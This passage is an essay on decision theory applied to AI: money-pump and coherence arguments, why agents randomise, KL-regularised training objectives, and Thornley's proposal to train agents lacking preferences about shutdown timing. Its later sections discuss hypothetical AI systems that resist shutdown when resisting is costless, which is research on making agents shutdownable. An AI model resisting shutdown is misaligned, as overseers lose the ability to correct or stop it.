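If everyone maximises expected utility, the last three kinds lead to the same probabilities of actions. Otherwise they can differ. Consider a game where Row gets 4 from top and 3 from bottom if Column plays left, and 0 from top and 1 from bottom if he plays right. Column maximises expected utility and wins by playing right against top or left against bottom, so he will mix only if he thinks top and bottom are equally likely. Row gives extra weight to small probabilities. If Column plays right with probability 0.34, Row has two best replies. She can always play top, or have a device play bottom 99.6% of the time, which leaves her a tiny chance of winning 4 and she gives that chance extra weight. Neither reply makes top and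 bottom equally likely, so there is no black-box equilibrium.

The game has a mixed black-box equilibrium in which Column thinks Row is about equally likely to have chosen either of these strategies, and Column plays right with probability 0.34. If Row has no randomising device and must choose a definite action, the equilibrium in beliefs requires Column to play right with probability 0.38. Giving Row a device therefore changes the odds she must expect from Column, although Column's preferences are linear and haven't changed.

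## What do coherence arguments establish about artificial agents that randomise?

Some writers on AI safety use money pumps to predict what capable AI systems will be like. If a system that departs from expected utility theory loses money to anyone who knows its preferences, both its builders and the system itself have a reason to remove the departures. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007 and 2008. He imagines someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and who therefore wastes a lot of time taking taxis from one city to the next.

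### From avoiding losses to expected utility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of his examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No single exchange rate explains her trades, because she first treats an orange as worth at least four apples and then sells one for two. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that doesn't waste what it wants must behave as if it had consistent prices, even if it never thinks of a price.

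Yudkowsky treats probabilities in the same way, as the numbers by which an agent must multiply utilities to avoid waste. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. If they pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 on heads and $0.70 for one worth $1 on tails, they have spent $1.30 to get back $1. Yudkowsky admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that people may be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a much more capable system, so it would look coherent to them.

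Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises.

1. For each von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom, a series of trades can lead any agent that violates it to a guaranteed loss.
2. AI systems roughly as capable as people will not be open to such losses.
3. Knowing that a system acts like an expected-utility maximiser helps to predict what it will do.

The premises concern only how the system is disposed to choose, so it doesn't need to contain a utility function or calculate with one.

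Bales rejects the first premise because nobody has found such a series of trades for agents that violate continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B than any gamble between A and C. If it also prefers A minus a penny to B, it will pay a penny to eliminate a 10% risk of C, a 1% risk or even a 0.1% risk. That seems excessive, but each payment does remove a risk of C. Bales doubts that a capable AI system would have to avoid such payments.

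Despite this gap in the argument, independence still rules out preferring a mixture of two lotteries to both of them. Even without continuity, it implies that every mixture ranks between the two.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

Elliott Thornley argues more broadly that there are no "coherence theorems". Many writers on AI safety refer to such theorems, which supposedly prove that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and its counterparts by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey derive expected utility from axioms, without mentioning losses. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) also classes the von Neumann-Morgenstern result as a representation theorem, which proves that preferences meeting certain assumptions fit a formula. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they restrict only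 an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley concentrates on that axiom. An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have what he calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

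There is also a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose an agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A minus a dollar. It has a gap between B and each of the other two options, so its preferences allow both swaps. If it tosses a fair coin over each swap, it loses the dollar a quarter of the time. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. The agent can still toss a coin over the first swap, but if it gets B, it keeps B. The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, because it doesn't prefer A minus a dollar to B, but the agent does have to remember that it once had A.

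Some commenters thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. One offered a theorem about an agent that names a price for moving from any possible world to any other. Suppose no round trip makes the agent pay a positive total. Then if it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it only excludes cycles. Another commenter uses "coherence theorem" for any result of the form "if you avoid this kind of self-defeating behaviour, you have that kind of consistency". Thornley answers that results in such a broad category need not support the conclusion that AI systems will maximise expected utility.

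Thornley and his main critic agree on most of the mathematics, including that the argument needs complete preferences, but disagree about whether earlier writers made a mistake or just left an assumption unstated. Thornley's complaint matters more for agents that randomise. The theorem about prices concerns definite worlds rather than lotteries, so it has no bearing on linearity. It also assumes that the agent names one price for each move, which excludes agents that respond differently to the same offer on different occasions.

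Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model a system's behaviour, but he leaves the question open. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the claim in her title, where being goal-directed means consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a force need not make an agent's value linear in probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers either A or B to nothing, but most prefers even odds of the two. It can consistently make the outcomes it favours more likely while tossing a coin to choose between them.

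### Bets built from someone else's coin

The alignment researcher John Wentworth also denies that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem, but his reason is that it takes probabilities for granted. In the discussion under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, he argues that only completeness and the absence of cycles are conditions of coherence, and neither involves probability. Violating independence can also seem incoherent because it can lead someone to pay to throw a switch and then pay to throw it back, but this is a sure waste only if the stated odds are correct. Someone who thinks throwing the switch changes the odds may consider it a good deal.

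Wentworth compares this to "statistical arbitrage" in finance, which makes money only if the trader's model is right, and cites Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in the 1990s. He expects real systems to face the kind of pressure described by theorems that derive an agent's probabilities instead of assuming them, such as the Dutch book theorems and the complete class theorem.

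Another participant replies that a trader needs only one source of randomness whose odds everyone accepts, such as a well-tested coin or a quantum random number generator. The trader can use it to build bets and to measure the agent's other beliefs. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and is indifferent between a 60% chance of A (with B otherwise) and a bet that gives A if it rains and B if it doesn't. The agent then assigns rain a probability of 60%. Wentworth accepts this for a system that first estimates probabilities and then chooses. But a system may act as if it followed these two steps without having a separate part for each. The trader then has no clear way to build a bet to which the system assigns particular odds.

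This is a good reply to the worry that nobody knows the right odds, but the method of measuring beliefs already assumes something about how the agent values mixtures. Suppose an agent values a chance p of getting A, with B otherwise, at p(5 − 4p). It prefers A to B, since A for certain is worth 1 and B is worth 0. But a 50% chance of A and a 75% chance of A are both worth 1.5. If the agent thinks rain is 50% likely, it will be indifferent between the bet on rain and either lottery, so the trader can't tell whether it believes 50% or 75%. Betweenness would remove the ambiguity, because the agent would then always prefer a higher chance of A. An argument for betweenness therefore can't rely on this method.

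The trader's random number generator also doesn't help with probabilities that the agent chooses and others can read. Unlike a roulette player, the agent in the guessing game can change its chance of winning by changing the odds it sets. The trader can use the generator to test how the agent ranks lotteries with fixed odds, but not to find out which lottery the agent will get by changing its own odds.

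### When the agent tosses the coin

If the trader supplies the coin, the money pumps test only the agent's value function. If the agent tosses a private coin instead, the trader doesn't know what the agent holds afterwards. This gives the agent little protection, because the trader can make an offer that applies to only one result, and an agent that wants to undo that result will reveal it by accepting.

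Secrecy matters more for a different kind of loss. Suppose the agent plays the guessing game against the trader, winning $1.10 if the trader guesses wrong and losing $1 if the trader guesses right. If the agent uses a fair coin that the trader can't see, it gains 5 cents a round on average. If the trader knows that the agent plays heads 70% of the time, the agent loses 37 cents a round on average, and if the trader can see the coin, the agent loses $1 every time. These losses can occur even if the agent's value is linear in money. So a system that loses to traders may only be failing to keep its choices unpredictable, and pressure to avoid losses may lead it to randomise more carefully rather than stop randomising.

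Money pumps that exploit a preference for mixtures also require the trader to return after the first random draw and offer the agent another. If a system draws an action at random and carries it out at once, the trader has no time to do this. If there is a delay, the system can protect itself by taking account of the risks it has already run or by keeping to its plan, but either defence requires it to know that the first draw took place.

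Remembering an earlier toss can be harder for an AI system than for a mother with two children. A system may start each task without any memory of earlier ones, and many copies may run at the same time. A trader could take the result of one copy's toss to a fresh copy, which would see only that it had A for certain and would pay to toss again. A reliable record of the first toss would prevent this. Without one, the copies may together pay for a series of useless tosses, even if each copy values its choices sensibly.

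### What randomising reveals about a system

A system that chooses A 70% of the time and B the rest could still have a value function that is linear in probabilities. Expected-utility maximisers may randomise when they are indifferent, when someone predicts their choices, or when they can't tell one decision from another. The system's response to a small bonus for one option can help distinguish some of the possible explanations, but not all of them.

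| Why the system randomises | How it responds to a small bonus | What removes the reason to randomise |
|---|---|---|
| It is indifferent | It always takes the improved option | The bonus |
| A predictor reads its odds, as in the guessing game | It keeps tossing a fair coin | Hiding its odds |
| It can't tell two decisions apart | Its odds shift slightly | A working memory |
| It values having the chances spread out | Its odds shift slightly | A change in what it values |
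| It has a preferential gap | Its odds may not change | A larger bonus, in some cases |

It also doesn't help to say that the system must be maximising something, because every program acts as if it were maximising some utility function, as a commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* observes. If a program always does the same thing, for example, we can assign a utility of 1 to doing that and 0 to everything else. The commenter looks for a restriction that would exclude such functions but finds none that works. Requiring simplicity would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring utility to depend only on the present state of the world would exclude people who wish they could prevent past suffering. Requiring the function to be one a person could understand would exclude a system that pursued an octopus's values.

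Even this trick doesn't explain why a program randomises with particular odds. If the program sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, both must have the highest utility, which permits any odds. To explain why it chooses A 70% of the time, one has to assign utility to the odds themselves, with a function that peaks at 0.7. But a function of this kind can be made to fit any odds, as it could when the mother's outcomes included her children's chances. It therefore doesn't meet Bales's third premise, which requires the model to make useful predictions.

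An example from another forum discussion uses a version of matching pennies in which a random device chooses for any player that doesn't choose for itself. One agent never chooses, a second always tosses a coin, and a third works out the equilibrium and plays it. All three play heads about half the time with no pattern, so no record of their moves could show which was which.

### A training objective that is non-linear in the odds

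The strongest case of deliberate non-linearity in AI comes from the way developers train systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by receiving numerical rewards for what it does. Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. If π(a) is the probability that the system takes action a, π₀(a) is its probability under the reference policy and r(a) is the reward, the training objective is

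J(π) = sum over a of π(a)r(a) − β × sum over a of π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β scales the penalty. The reward term is linear in the probabilities, but the penalty is not.

To find the best policy, consider moving a small amount of probability from action b to action a. For each unit moved, J changes by

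r(a) − r(b) − β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))].

At the best policy this must be zero for every pair of actions, so log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − r(a)/β is the same for all of them. It follows that

π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and β = 1. The best policy takes the better action with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. This probability rises to 88% with β = 0.5 and to above 99.99% with β = 0.1.

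| Chance of the better action | 0% | 50% | 73% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0.69 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| J | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

A fair toss between the two actions scores higher than taking either action for certain, which violates betweenness. Nobody predicts the system or reads its odds here, and it acts only once. The outcome map is linear, so the curvature comes entirely from how J ranks the resulting lotteries.

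Which random draw the developers count also matters. Suppose they toss a fair coin to choose between a policy that always takes the better action and one that always takes the worse, and then score the installed policy. The average score is −0.19. A single policy that tosses a fair coin itself scores 0.5, although both methods produce the better action half the time. So J is linear in the probability of the developers' coin but not in the system's own probabilities, just as a mother may care about only the final toss.

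This does not show that the trained system prefers a 73% chance to certainty. The training procedure uses the score J to adjust the system, and a system can produce actions in those proportions without caring about the proportions. Its users could also have it always take its most probable action, which would raise the 73% to 100% without further training. To find out whether it values mixtures, one would have to test whether it would pay for a coin toss when it could refuse one. J does show that developers can have good reasons to optimise something non-linear in probabilities. Here they want to limit how far training changes the system, and a weighted sum of rewards for single actions can't express that aim.

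### Training a system to choose at random

In work published in 2025, Thornley goes further and proposes that developers train agents to choose randomly between certain options, so that future systems don't resist when people try to shut them down. Two theorems suggest that under mild conditions an agent will nearly always have a preference about when it is shut down. Both theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so he would train agents to have incomplete ones.

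He calls a possible "life" of an agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. His main condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

- the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
- it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. He proposes that no bonus, however large, should make an agent prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another. He thinks it would be easier to train agents to lack these preferences than to train them to be obedient, because the lack of preference doesn't depend on complicated human preferences.

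With further conditions, POST implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and is equally likely to be shut down early, after making 4, or late, after making 10. By giving up one paperclip in either case, it could raise the chance of the late shutdown to 90%. An ordinary maximiser would give up the paperclip, because the average number it expects to make would rise from 7 to 8.4. Thornley's agent would refuse, because it compares 4 with 3 if shutdown is early and 10 with 9 if it is late.

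The training method relies on forgetting. If an agent can always tell what situation it is in, some deterministic policy is optimal in the standard models of reinforcement learning. Thornley therefore gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevents it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. For illustration, suppose an agent chooses between a short and a long trajectory twice, and gets a reward of 1 each time, or only ½ the second time if it repeats its choice. If it chooses the long one with probability p on each occasion, its expected total is

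2 − ½[p² + (1 − p)²].

This is 1.5 if it always makes the same choice and 1.75 if it tosses a fair coin each time. An agent with a memory would alternate and get 2.

So the agent randomises for the same reason as the absent-minded driver, and its total reward can be linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. On Thornley's definition it has no preference between the two lengths, but the training doesn't require it to have any attitude that an expected-utility maximiser couldn't have. The important question is whether it still behaves this way outside training. Thornley and his coauthors report that the method works well on simple reinforcement-learning agents, but these are far less capable than systems that could understand and prevent their own shutdown.

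An agent that chooses randomly between different lengths might sometimes resist shutdown. Thornley extends his condition to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to exactly the same lengths. If resisting and complying both leave some chance of every length, the agent can compare them, and it won't give up anything it values to change the odds. This works when resisting requires giving something up. When it doesn't, ignoring the odds gives the agent no reason to avoid resisting.

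Another objection is that the agent might complete its preferences to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley replies that the agent can instead protect itself by making a plan and keeping to it. Gustafsson thinks that keeping to such a plan can be irrational, but Thornley points out that a designer only needs to know whether an agent can do so. The plan requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, while the training hides the lengths it chose in earlier episodes. Both are possible as long as the agent can remember its choices within an episode.

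It is less clear how such an agent should value tossing a coin to choose between lotteries. Suppose that it averages its expected utility given a short trajectory with its expected utility given a long one, with equal weights. Lottery L gives a 90% chance of a short trajectory worth 4 and a 10% chance of a long one worth 0. Lottery M gives a 10% chance of a short trajectory worth 0 and a 90% chance of a long one worth 4. Each is worth 2 to the agent. If it treats a fair toss between them as a one-stage lottery, short and long trajectories are each worth 3.6 on average, so the toss is worth 3.6 and the agent prefers it to either lottery. If it values L and M separately and then averages over the coin, the toss is worth 2. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would value L, M and the toss at 3.6 each. A designer who wants the agent to ignore the odds of shutdown therefore also has to decide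 whether it should reduce its own coin tosses to one-stage lotteries.
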